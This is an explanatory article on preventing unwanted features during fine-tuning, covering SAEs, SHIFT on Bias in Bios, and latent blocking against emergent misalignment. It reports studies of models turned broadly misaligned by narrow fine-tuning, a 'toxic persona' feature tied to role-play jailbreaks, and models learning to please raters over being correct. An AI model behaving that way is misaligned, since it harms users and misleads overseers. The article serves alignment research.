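# Keeping unwanted internal features inactive when a language model is fine-tuned

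## What fine-tuning leaves open and what an internal feature is

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller, more specific dataset. For example, a bank might train a general-purpose model on a few thousand questions about mortgages with good answers. The new model usually does the task better than the base model, meaning the model just before fine-tuning. It may also differ from the base model in unintended ways, because a dataset always has properties besides the one its makers care about. One proposed remedy acts on the model's internal features, which are patterns in its intermediate computations that tend to stand for recognisable concepts. Researchers look for these features, decide which ones the task should not depend on, and constrain the training so that those features stay inactive.

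### Several rules, one dataset

Suppose that a recruiter fine-tunes a model to sort short biographies into nurses and engineers, using a dataset in which every nurse is a woman and every engineer is a man. A classifier could get every example right by relying on either job vocabulary ("ward", "turbine") or pronouns ("she", "he"). Testing on biographies held out from the same dataset cannot distinguish these two classifiers, because those biographies follow the same pattern. The classifiers would disagree on a biography of a male nurse, which the first would label a nurse and the second an engineer.

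Training may also produce a mix of the two rules. Each biography can be described by two numbers, the first for job vocabulary (positive for nursing, negative for engineering) and the second for gendered words (positive for female, negative for male). A typical female nurse is (2, 1) and a typical male engineer is (−2, −1). A rule that averages the two numbers and answers "nurse" above zero classifies both correctly. It also classifies a male nurse at (2, −1) correctly, with a score of 0.5. But if a male nurse's biography hardly mentions his work, at (0.5, −1), the score is −0.25 and the rule misclassifies him as an engineer. The rule's dependence on gender shows up as an error only when there is little evidence about the job.

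Gender is a spurious feature here because it predicts the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the intended task. Experiments with real biographies have the same structure, with a profession classifier that picks up gender. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and health records, they found that changing something as arbitrary as the random seed could alter behaviour on specially designed tests without affecting held-out performance.

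They distinguish this from a case where the spurious feature does help on the training distribution. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected some of the surgeons' judgement, so a classifier that ignored them would have scored worse on similar photographs. The distinction matters when trying to keep a feature inactive. If job words are enough to identify the occupation in every biography, forbidding the use of gender doesn't reduce accuracy. But if a tenth of the biographies contain no job words, it lowers accuracy on data like the training data, and that loss doesn't mean the method has failed.

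*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) documents associations between sentence templates and subject domains in language models that had already gone through many rounds of training. Researchers can also create such a correlation on purpose. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered restaurant reviews so that every positive one mentioned the ambiance and no negative one did. This left 4,038 examples for training, and 4,279 counter-examples were kept for testing.

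Ordinary training cannot separate the intended rule from the accidental one. It computes a loss, a number measuring how badly the model predicts the training answers, and changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty in causal terms. These updates mix the part of the signal that makes the task learnable with the part that merely accompanies it, so the model learns both together.

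### Activations, layers and LoRA

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to its numbers, based partly on the lists for earlier tokens. This running list is called the residual stream. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as encoding everything computed about the current token up to a given layer. The numbers the model computes for a particular text are called activations. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer computes. They don't vary with the text, but fine-tuning changes them.

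Many of the experiments on this subject do not retrain all the weights. They use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. A layer that used to multiply its input x by a weight matrix W0 now computes

y = W0 x + B A x

where W0 stays frozen and training touches only the thin matrices A and B. If W0 has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, A is 32 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 32, some 262,000 numbers together, or 1.6% of the original. B starts at zero, so the model begins exactly as the base model. Switching the add-on off at any later point brings the base model back, which is handy for methods that keep comparing the two. LoRA limits how much can change, though, and offers no protection against learning the wrong thing: a single adapter of rank one has been enough for the broad misbehaviour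 described below.

### Features as directions

A feature is a direction in a model's activations, meaning a particular combination of many numbers, that tends to stand for a recognisable concept such as "female" or "nursing". Some papers call it a latent. Single numbers in the activations mostly do not stand for such concepts on their own. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that individual neurons tend to respond in several unrelated contexts. A proposed explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction. Directions can outnumber dimensions if only a few of them are in use at a time.

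The common tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. For an activation vector h it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

h_hat = W_dec z

where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, z lists how active each feature is, and the columns of W_dec are the features' directions. Training pushes h_hat towards h while charging a price for activity in z. Cunningham and colleagues use the squared distance between h and h_hat plus a small multiple of the sum of the entries of z. Other versions simply keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero.

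The biographies give an example small enough to work by hand. Let h have just the two coordinates from before, and let the dictionary hold four features:

| Feature | Direction | Activity for h = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| nursing words | (1, 0) | 1.8 |
| engineering words | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| female words | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| male words | (0, −1) | 0 |

The rows of W_enc are the same four directions, and every entry of b_enc is −0.2. For the female nurse, W_enc h is (2, −2, 1, −1). Adding the bias gives (1.8, −2.2, 0.8, −1.2), and ReLU turns this into z = (1.8, 0, 0.8, 0). The reconstruction is 1.8 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (1.8, 0.8), which is close to h = (2, 1).

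The experiments repeatedly use steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, and ablation, which removes the feature's contribution. Subtracting 0.8 × (0, 1) from h ablates "female words" and leaves (2, 0.2), where the 0.2 is gender signal that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The same ablation changes nothing for the male nurse at (2, −1), because "female words" was already at zero and "male words" carries the information. Projecting out the whole direction would remove the gender signal in both cases by setting the second coordinate to exactly zero. Keeping one named feature inactive is therefore weaker than removing a concept, and the gap widens when a larger dictionary divides one concept among several features, which researchers call feature splitting.

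Real dictionaries are far larger. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) searched 2.1 million features of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. That is too many to label by hand, and automatic labels vary in quality. Cunningham and colleagues scored how well such descriptions predicted a feature's activity, and the scores in a sample of five ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. Interventions give firmer evidence of what a feature does. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that responded to apostrophes, the model's prediction of the letter "s" fell the most, as one would expect if the model used the feature for possessives and contractions.

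### Emergent misalignment, the usual test case

Most experiments with feature constraints concern emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and got harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Wang and colleagues saw the same after training a model on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model proposed robbing a bank. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment by three conditions. Fine-tuning must cause the increase in misaligned behaviour. Both the prompts and the misaligned content must be out-of-domain, meaning outside the subject of the fine-tuning data; prompts like those in the data are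 in-domain. The change must also be more than a loss of competence. Under this definition, a model that gives more bad medical advice after being trained on bad medical advice does not show emergent misalignment.

As with the biographies, more than one rule fits the data. The model could learn to write insecure code when asked for code, or it could learn to be malicious. The broad effect largely disappears when the same insecure code is presented as teaching material for a security course, which suggests that the implied intent causes much of it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues therefore treat a malicious persona as the spurious feature, because the instructions used to generate the code put it into every example. It is less clear whether training would ever find the narrow rule unaided. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule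 for one narrow dataset and found no strong run that fitted the data as well with better broad alignment. Failing to find such a run on one dataset does not show that no such solution exists.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) challenges the persona account. It uses the base model's activations to measure how far a prompt is from the training data, and predicts from this how badly the fine-tuned model will answer. Closer prompts tended to get worse answers (an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and "evilness" over 12 settings). Rewriting the same content from advice into code, or the reverse, cut misalignment by about half. The direction associated with misalignment in one fine-tuned model sometimes had little in common with the direction in another, which is a problem for any plan to find one bad feature and block it in every model.

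Reported misalignment rates also need careful interpretation. Usually, a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 for alignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the original experiment gave a rate of 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a seemingly instant recovery from misalignment came largely from differences in the length of the training answers. Comparisons within one study, using the same questions and judge, are therefore more reliable than comparisons between papers.

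### What "inactive" can mean

Papers that promise to keep a feature inactive aim at different things.

The simplest way to keep a feature inactive is to set it to zero. Concept ablation fine-tuning does this by removing a chosen direction from the residual stream while the model trains. Later layers can't use anything that earlier layers write along that direction, so a weight change that works through it doesn't reduce the loss. When Nadaf removed a small set of persona directions throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0% in one 14-billion-parameter model, but the narrow behaviour that the data were meant to teach also disappeared. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object to ablation on principle because the base model may have a legitimate use for the direction, and they see the problem as the new reliance on it that fine-tuning creates.

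Latent blocking has a more modest aim, to hold the feature at or below the base model's level. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, run a frozen copy of the base model on the same text and add to the loss, for each chosen feature associated with misalignment, the term

ReLU(z_tuned − z_base)²

If the "female words" feature has an activation of 0.8 in the base model and 1.1 in the model being trained, the penalty is (1.1 − 0.8)² = 0.09. If its activation in the model being trained is 0.5, the penalty is zero. For features whose decline goes with misbehaviour, the subtraction is reversed. The feature can still be quite active wherever it was active before, and training can still increase it if the gain elsewhere outweighs the penalty. GRASP, proposed by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, has a related aim but acts on the weights. It removes the component along the suspect direction from each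 update and leaves what the base model already had in that direction.

Preventative steering adds the direction of an unwanted trait to the model's activations during training, and is meant to remove the pressure on the weights to strengthen that feature themselves. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) writes the steered activation as h + αe, where e is the trait's direction and α is the steering strength. Suppose that fitting the data well requires a value of 3 along that direction and the base model produces 1. Steering supplies the missing 2, so the weights don't need to learn it, and the value should return to about 1 once steering stops. The feature is therefore more active during training than the base model alone would make it, which is the opposite of ablation. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al.,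 2026) places two other techniques in the same family: openly prompting for the unwanted trait during training, and subtracting the trait's score from the reward.

Measuring the feature during training can therefore confirm that one method worked but be uninformative about another. With ablation, the feature's activation should be zero. With latent blocking, it should be no higher than in the frozen copy. Preventative steering can only be judged with the steering switched off.

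### Changing the data instead

The usual alternative is to change the training data rather than constrain the model's internals. The recruiter could add biographies of male nurses and female engineers until gender no longer predicts the label. Bhalla and colleagues describe using a classifier to find the examples or tokens whose training signal comes from the unwanted concept, then dropping them or giving them less weight. Kaczér and colleagues mix in general examples of good behaviour, from 1% to 50% of the data. Adding random examples made answers less coherent. Adding examples that deliberately misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned model does gave the best overall result of the methods they compared, including preventative steering. A feature constraint therefore needs some advantage over changing the data to be worth using.

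Remedies that change the training data are sometimes hard to use. Counter-examples may not exist, or may be expensive to write. If the unwanted property runs through every example, as the malicious intent does in the insecure code, filtering it out leaves nothing to train on. Bhalla and colleagues found that deleting tokens worked less reliably for broad, diffuse traits. A company that sells fine-tuning through an API (an interface through which customers submit their own data) does not write the dataset, and Kaczér and colleagues note that the danger can be hard to detect from the data alone. The company could still mix in safe examples of its own, though training takes more computing the more it adds. Emergent misalignment surprised the people who found it, and a trainer who does not yet know which property is spurious cannot tell which counter-examples to collect.

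## Removing spurious features from a trained classifier by hand

A trainer who cannot say in advance which property is spurious can still look at what the model has learned. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of reading a model's features one by one and removing the irrelevant ones. They called their procedure SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming, and tried it on a real version of the recruiter's problem. The version of the paper they published at the ICLR conference (2025) added a second, larger model.

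### The procedure

SHIFT repairs a classifier that has already been trained. The classifier combines a language model, whose weights stay frozen, with a probe, which is a small linear classifier trained on the model's activations. The language model reads a biography, and its activations at one layer are averaged over all the tokens. The probe multiplies each number in that average by a weight and adds up the results to choose between two professions.

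The repair takes four steps. The researchers first estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature inside the language model contributes to the probe's answers on the training data, and select the few dozen with the largest effects. A person then examines each one and decides whether it is relevant to the task. Next, the researchers set the rejected features to zero whenever the model runs. Finally, they can retrain the probe on the same data with those features still at zero.

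Retraining uses the same data that led the classifier to rely on gender, but the probe now receives activations that have lost most of their gender information, so job vocabulary is the easier way to lower the loss. This step is also the closest to later methods, which suppress features while the language model's own weights change.

### Estimating the effect of an ablation

The direct way to measure a feature's effect is to run the classifier twice on the same biography, once normally and once with the feature set to zero, and subtract the first loss from the second. The loss is −log of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct profession. If setting the feature to zero lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.4, the feature's effect is log 2, or about 0.69.

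This is too slow to do for every feature. Marks and colleagues attached sixteen autoencoders to the parts of their smaller model that feed the probe, each with about 33,000 features, so the direct way would take half a million extra runs per biography. They use slopes instead. Backpropagation, the calculation by which training finds how the loss responds to each weight, also gives the rate at which the loss responds to each feature. If the feature's present value is a, then

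effect of ablation ≈ slope × (0 − a)

and a single backward pass gives this estimate for all the features.

The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate as the feature is reduced to zero, which is inaccurate when the classifier is already very sure of its answer. For example, if the loss depends on a feature a as log(1 + e^(−5a)) and a is 0.8, setting the feature to zero raises the loss from 0.018 to 0.693, a true effect of 0.675. But the curve is nearly flat at 0.8, with a slope of only −0.09, so the estimate is 0.07. Using the average slope over ten evenly spaced values from zero up towards a gives an estimate of 0.77, which is too high but much closer. Marks and colleagues found the simple estimate accurate for most features but too low in the earliest parts of the network, so they used the averaged one.

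They add up a feature's effects over the tokens of each biography, average these sums over all biographies, and keep the feature if the absolute value of the average exceeds a threshold. They call the surviving features and the connections between them a feature circuit. The circuit also contains error terms, which are the parts of the activations that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct. In the 2024 experiments, these errors made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Nobody can read or label them, so any gender information they carry stays in the model.

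### The Bias in Bios experiment

Bias in Bios is a dataset of real professional biographies labeled by occupation and gender. Marks and colleagues drew two sets from it. The training set, which they call ambiguous, contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts profession perfectly. The balanced test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They used two language models, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters) and Google's Gemma-2-2B (about two billion).

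The Pythia circuit had 67 features and the Gemma circuit had 46. For each feature, the researchers looked at the passages from a large general text collection that activated it most and at the tokens it made more or less likely. One feature responded to words about women in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", so they removed it. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant, which left 12 in Pythia and 3 in Gemma.

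Such judgements depend on features that people can understand. Volunteers, mostly machine-learning researchers, rated the interpretability of Pythia's most influential features for this task at 81.5 out of 100 on average. Individual neurons selected in the same way averaged 36.0, and the study's researchers gave up on a version of SHIFT with neurons because they couldn't tell which ones to remove. Some of Gemma's autoencoder features were also hard to interpret. These were active mainly on the marker that opens every text and could have large effects on the output, but nobody could say what they represented, so the researchers neither inspected nor ablated them.

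These are the results on the balanced set, in per cent. "Gender" is the classifier's accuracy when its answers are treated as guesses at gender, so the ideal is 50. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Pythia | Gender, Gemma | Worst group, Pythia | Worst group, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
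| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Keyword probe | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
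| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

Combining the profession and gender figures gives the classifier's accuracy separately for people who fitted the training pattern (male professors and female nurses) and those who didn't (female professors and male nurses). In the first group, an answer that matches the profession also matches the gender, while in the second it can match only one of them. Pythia's 61.9% and 87.4% therefore imply that the original classifier was correct for about 99% of the first group and about a quarter of the second. These figures became roughly 92% and 85% after ablation, then 95% and 91% after retraining. The bias did not return even though gender still predicted every label in the retraining data.

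Retraining the probe mattered much more for Gemma. Ablation alone reduced its gender score almost to chance, but also left one group at 50% accuracy. A new probe on the same ablated activations reached 95.0%, so the information about profession must have survived. The old probe's weights no longer suited the ablated activations. A trainer who stopped after the ablation would have wrongly concluded that removing gender had made profession impossible to predict.

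Ablating the same number of random features had no effect, so the improvement depended on which features were removed. A more informative comparison used labels to select the features. The researchers ranked the circuit's features by how much they contributed to predicting gender on the balanced set, and ablated as many as SHIFT had. Choosing features by human judgement worked about as well as this ranking on Pythia and somewhat worse on Gemma, even though it used no labels that separated gender from profession. Applying the same label-based ranking to neurons failed, because the neurons most involved in predicting gender were also useful for predicting profession.

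The keyword probe, which needs no autoencoder, is the strongest competitor to SHIFT in the table. The researchers wrote down twenty words connected with the two jobs, such as "triage" and "tenure", and trained a probe only on how similar each biography's activations were to the activations for those words. Because this probe is trained on its restricted inputs, the fair comparison is with SHIFT after retraining, which beats it by about ten points on Pythia and five on Gemma. That is a real advantage, but a list of twenty words takes far fewer resources to produce than a set of autoencoders.

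The Gemma experiment's starting point of 67.7% is a deliberately bad case, so it is weak evidence of how strongly a typical Gemma classifier would depend on gender. Many layers did equally well on the training data, so the researchers used the balanced set to find the layer whose ordinary classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. They did not tune SHIFT itself on that set.

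### Would a list of words have done the same?

Gender is explicit in these texts, and many features in the Pythia circuit simply detect gendered pronouns or names. If removing gender only requires disabling the features that detect a few words, success here is weak evidence that SHIFT could remove a concept that a model has to infer from context.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) repeated the Pythia experiment with ablations in different parts of the model. Before ablation, the classifier scored 59% on profession. Ablating gender features everywhere, as in the original study, raised this to 88%. Ablating them only in the embedding gave 86%, and only in the later layers gave 84%. The embedding is the list of numbers that a token receives before any layer has processed it, so a feature there can respond only to the token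 itself, not to its context.

Critics of the experiment found that ten of the 55 rejected features belonged to the embedding. Removing just those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group, while removing the other 45 gave 84% and only 58.5%. The critics also tried a method that used no features. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained an ordinary probe on an early layer, using the biased set. It reached 93.7%, with 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. At the later layer that the original study had used, deletion reached only 86.5%. With a different language model, a probe on the embeddings alone reached 92.7% after the same deletion, so the task hardly required a language model.

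The critics argued that Bias in Bios cannot show whether SHIFT is a good method, but they did not conclude that it is a bad one. They proposed trying it where single words would not be enough, such as on a classifier for deception or on a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training and may favour flattery over correctness.

### What Marks takes from the experiment

Marks has accepted much of this. He thinks the success of token deletion means the task was easier than expected, and it makes him less confident that SHIFT would work on a more complicated correlation. He also doesn't base his case on discovering spurious correlations, since he is unsure whether interpretability helps people find them. In Bias in Bios, anyone who read a few dozen training examples would notice that all the professors were men.

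He does claim that once someone knows about the correlation, reading features gives them a way to remove it without labelled examples that separate gender from profession. He knows of only one other family of techniques that works without such examples, and the keyword probe belongs to it. His claim is narrower than the published one, which is that SHIFT works even when nobody knows the unintended signal beforehand.

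The restriction matters because such examples may never be available for some tasks. Marks and colleagues give the case of a language model trained on human ratings. Correct answers and answers that merely look correct earn the same reward whenever the rater can't tell them apart, so the model could learn to aim for either. Deleting words would not help, because no particular word marks an answer as written to please the rater. But if the model represents the two aims with different features, a person might recognise the wrong one and remove it.

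The objection removes most of the experimental support for that argument but does not refute it. Nothing in Bias in Bios suggests that someone reading a model's features could tell "what is true" from "what the rater believes", or that the model has separate features for the two.

People also disagree about how often the restriction will apply. A sceptic can argue that anyone prepared to train autoencoders and read through features could put the same effort into making examples that separate the two signals. This is true for biographies, as the balanced set shows. For human ratings, it seems possible where a better-informed expert can catch the rater's mistakes, and hard where no such expert exists. SHIFT would be especially valuable in those harder cases, but nobody could easily check there that it had worked.

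### From repair method to benchmark

Later researchers have mostly used SHIFT to judge autoencoders. The reasoning is that if a dictionary separates concepts properly, removing its gender features should cure the classifier and leave profession alone. Karvonen and colleagues turned this into a score,

S = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

where A stands for accuracy on balanced data and the oracle is a probe trained directly on the intended concept. If a biased probe starts at 60%, ablation raises it to 88% and the oracle reaches 95%, the score is 28/35, or 0.8.

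They also replaced the human reader with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which saw similar evidence and rated how each feature related to gender and to profession. Its agreement with human labels was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and it tended to miss related features. Scores with and without the model's ratings as a filter correlated strongly (0.81), so the unfiltered version, which needs no judge, is a reasonable substitute for comparing autoencoders. However, unfiltered scores can be misleading. On a companion metric, an autoencoder with random weights did fairly well when no judge checked whether its features were meaningful. The researchers attributed this to its having roughly 9,000 features active at once.

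Better dictionaries make SHIFT easier because a trainer can search fewer of them. A single autoencoder of a newer type, which keeps only the k largest feature activities, brought Pythia's accuracy to 90%, whereas the original study needed sixteen autoencoders to reach 88%.

On Gemma, however, the probes that Karvonen and colleagues trained relied mostly on profession, so there was little gender bias to remove. To get a measurable change, they reversed the test by ablating profession features and measuring the gain in gender accuracy. With professors and nurses, gender accuracy rose from 64% to 83% while profession accuracy fell from 86% to 65%. This tests the autoencoder equally well, but it removes no bias. How much a probe relied on gender also varied with the number of examples in each training step, and large batches left its gender accuracy below 55%. Whether a classifier needs repair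 can therefore depend on settings that seem unrelated to gender, which is an example, in a very small model, of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes the test, called Spurious Correlation Removal, among eight metrics run on more than 200 autoencoders. The benchmark uses ablation because it is a harder test than steering. Steering with a few features can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others, while setting features to zero removes a concept only if the researcher has found every feature that carries it. Matryoshka autoencoders, which are trained so that small parts of the dictionary reconstruct the activations on their own, did best. They were slightly worse than other autoencoders at reconstruction, the usual measure of quality, so choosing a dictionary by reconstruction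 error could lead to one that is worse for removing features. Simpler baseline methods beat autoencoders on several of the benchmark's tasks.

As a benchmark, SHIFT no longer tests its original claim that a person can pick out the features to remove without gender labels. The standard procedure, described in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), ranks features by the difference in their average activity between examples with and without the spurious attribute, and by default removes the top ten. This ranking requires gender labels. A high score means that a dictionary keeps gender in a few removable features, but it doesn't show that a person without labels would have picked them out. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also replaced human judgement when it repeated SHIFT with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts. It tried removing between 1 and 200 of the features that contributed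 most to predicting gender, instead of interpreting features to choose which to remove.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. The standard procedure leaves the biased probe unchanged after the ablation, but *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses the test to evaluate combinations of several dictionaries, describes training a modified classifier after removing the features. In the original Gemma experiment, that step raised the score from 76.0% to 95.0%.

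The test remained in use in 2026. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a new way to train autoencoders and reports better scores than a standard baseline on a small Pythia model, regardless of how many features are active at once. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) applies the score to language models after pruning, which deletes some of their weights. The kind of concept involved has changed little. Besides profession and gender, Karvonen and colleagues' datasets pair a product's category with its review rating, and individual words reveal a good deal about both category and rating.

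## Finding the features behind a bad behaviour by comparing models

With SHIFT, the user had only a few dozen features to read because the classifier had one narrow job. Emergent misalignment is harder to trace to specific features because the harmful answers can concern any subject, and a dictionary for a large chat model may hold millions of features. A trainer who has the model from before and after the harmful fine-tuning can narrow the search to features whose activity changed, then use steering to test whether they affect the behaviour.

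### Comparing GPT-4o with its misaligned copies

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on nine datasets of about 6,000 examples each. One contained insecure code, and the other eight contained obviously wrong answers on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They compared the resulting models using a single sparse autoencoder, so that each feature referred to the same direction in every model. They had trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of an early GPT-4o that was not yet a chat assistant.

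They gave each model 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as one asking what it would do as ruler of the world. For each feature, they subtracted its average activity in the original model from its average in the fine-tuned one. They then ranked the features by their increase across the nine misaligned models and took the top 1,000 as candidates.

A feature that becomes much more active after fine-tuning does not necessarily cause the bad behaviour. If a model has started to write like a villain, features for villainous language will be more active even if they only respond to text already written. The researchers therefore steered the original GPT-4o towards each candidate feature, at 0.4 times the activations' typical size, and counted misaligned answers. For the 40 features with the strongest effect, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest that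 kept incoherent answers to 10% or less, which left ten features.

Steering the original model towards these features made it misaligned without any fine-tuning, and steering the misaligned models away from them reduced the misalignment. The table ranks the ten features by how much they increased on the 44 prompts. The last column gives their rank by how much they increased on the fine-tuning data.

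| Feature | Rank on the 44 prompts | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

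The toxic persona feature had the strongest control over misalignment. In ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats it responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's restrictions), especially those that give the model a new character to play. A random jailbreak of that kind activates the feature more than a random harmless prompt 96% of the time, and more than a random jailbreak of another type 93% of the time. This is good evidence that the feature represents a kind of character and not just offensive words.

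The features also cause different kinds of misbehaviour. Steering towards the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering towards sarcasm and satire did. Steering with a single feature never reproduced the mixture of misbehaviour seen in any fine-tuned model, so blocking only the toxic persona would probably leave some misbehaviour in place.

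Steering can show that a direction produces a behaviour, but not whether using that direction lowers the loss during fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested this by measuring the training loss while they steered the original model towards the toxic persona. The loss fell on all the datasets of wrong advice and rose on nearly all the datasets of correct advice. Strengthening this feature therefore helps a model fit the wrong advice even if nothing else changes.

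*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* reports similar results from a similar procedure, including features for villains and for gaslighting. These studies all looked for features that had become more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines features that counteract the misbehaviour, which a search for increased activity could miss.

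### Three stages of selection in BLOCK-EM

Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched for features that had changed in either direction, because they needed a list for the penalty they add during fine-tuning. Their main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's eight-billion-parameter chat model. They first fine-tuned it on incorrect financial advice to get a misaligned copy. They took the features from a publicly available autoencoder, which has about 131,000 features for layer 20 of the model's 32 layers.

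The first stage measures how far each feature's activity shifted. For feature k, the shift is

Δ_k = average over prompts x of [ z̄_k,mis(x) − z̄_k,base(x) ]

where z̄_k(x) is the feature's activation averaged over all the tokens of x. The prompts are the same 44 that OpenAI's researchers used. If a feature averages 0.02 in the base model and 0.10 in the misaligned copy, its shift is 0.08. The 250 largest increases and the 250 largest decreases go through to the next stage.

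That stage is a steering test in two parts, called induce and repair. The researchers steer every token by α s d_k, where d_k is the feature's direction scaled to length one, s is the typical length of the activations at this layer (about 14.9), and α sets the strength. For induction, they push the base model the way fine-tuning had moved the feature and see whether misaligned answers increase. For repair, they push the misaligned copy the opposite way and see whether misaligned answers decrease. The score is the sum of the two effects:

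score = (M_base,steered − M_base) + (M_mis − M_mis,steered)

where M is the percentage of misaligned answers. Suppose that steering raises the base model's rate from 0% to 15% and lowers the misaligned copy's from 40% to 28%. The score is then 15 + 12 = 27 points. The 40 best-scoring features among those that rose and the 40 best among those that fell make up the shortlist.

This test uses the same strengths for every feature, 0.7 for induction and 0.4 for repair. That makes the comparison unfair, because a strength that barely affects the model along one direction may turn its answers into nonsense along another. In the third stage, the researchers therefore try a range of strengths for each feature and find the largest that keeps incoherent answers, including absurd and off-topic ones, to 10% or less. They rank the features by their effect at that strength and keep 20.

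To choose the 20 features for their main experiments, they kept only features that showed some induction and some repair, then ranked these by repair alone. Ranking by the sum of the two worked about equally well. The 20 features averaged 24 points for induction and repair combined, so a typical one has a clear but not overwhelming effect on its own.

### Correlation and cause

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether this selection mattered by repeating the fine-tuning with their latent-blocking penalty on other sets of features. If the selected features cause the bad behaviour, blocking other features should be less effective at preventing it.

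Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, so penalising just any 20 features is not enough. But this is a weak test, because most of the 131,000 features are probably inactive on financial advice, and a random 20 would have almost no activation to penalise.

A more demanding comparison used the 20 features with the largest shifts and skipped the steering tests. This reduced misalignment, but much less than the full procedure did. A large shift is therefore some evidence that a feature matters, though many of the features that shift most accompany the misbehaviour without causing it. In GPT-4o, for example, nine features increased more than the toxic persona did, and none of them made the final ten. Similarly, Anthropic's tool for comparing different models flagged thousands of candidate features, and the company reports confirming that several of them control specific behaviours.

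The direction of each shift matters too. The penalty suppressed misalignment much less when the researchers randomly swapped which features it kept from rising and which it kept from falling. It was also less effective when it constrained only one of these two groups.

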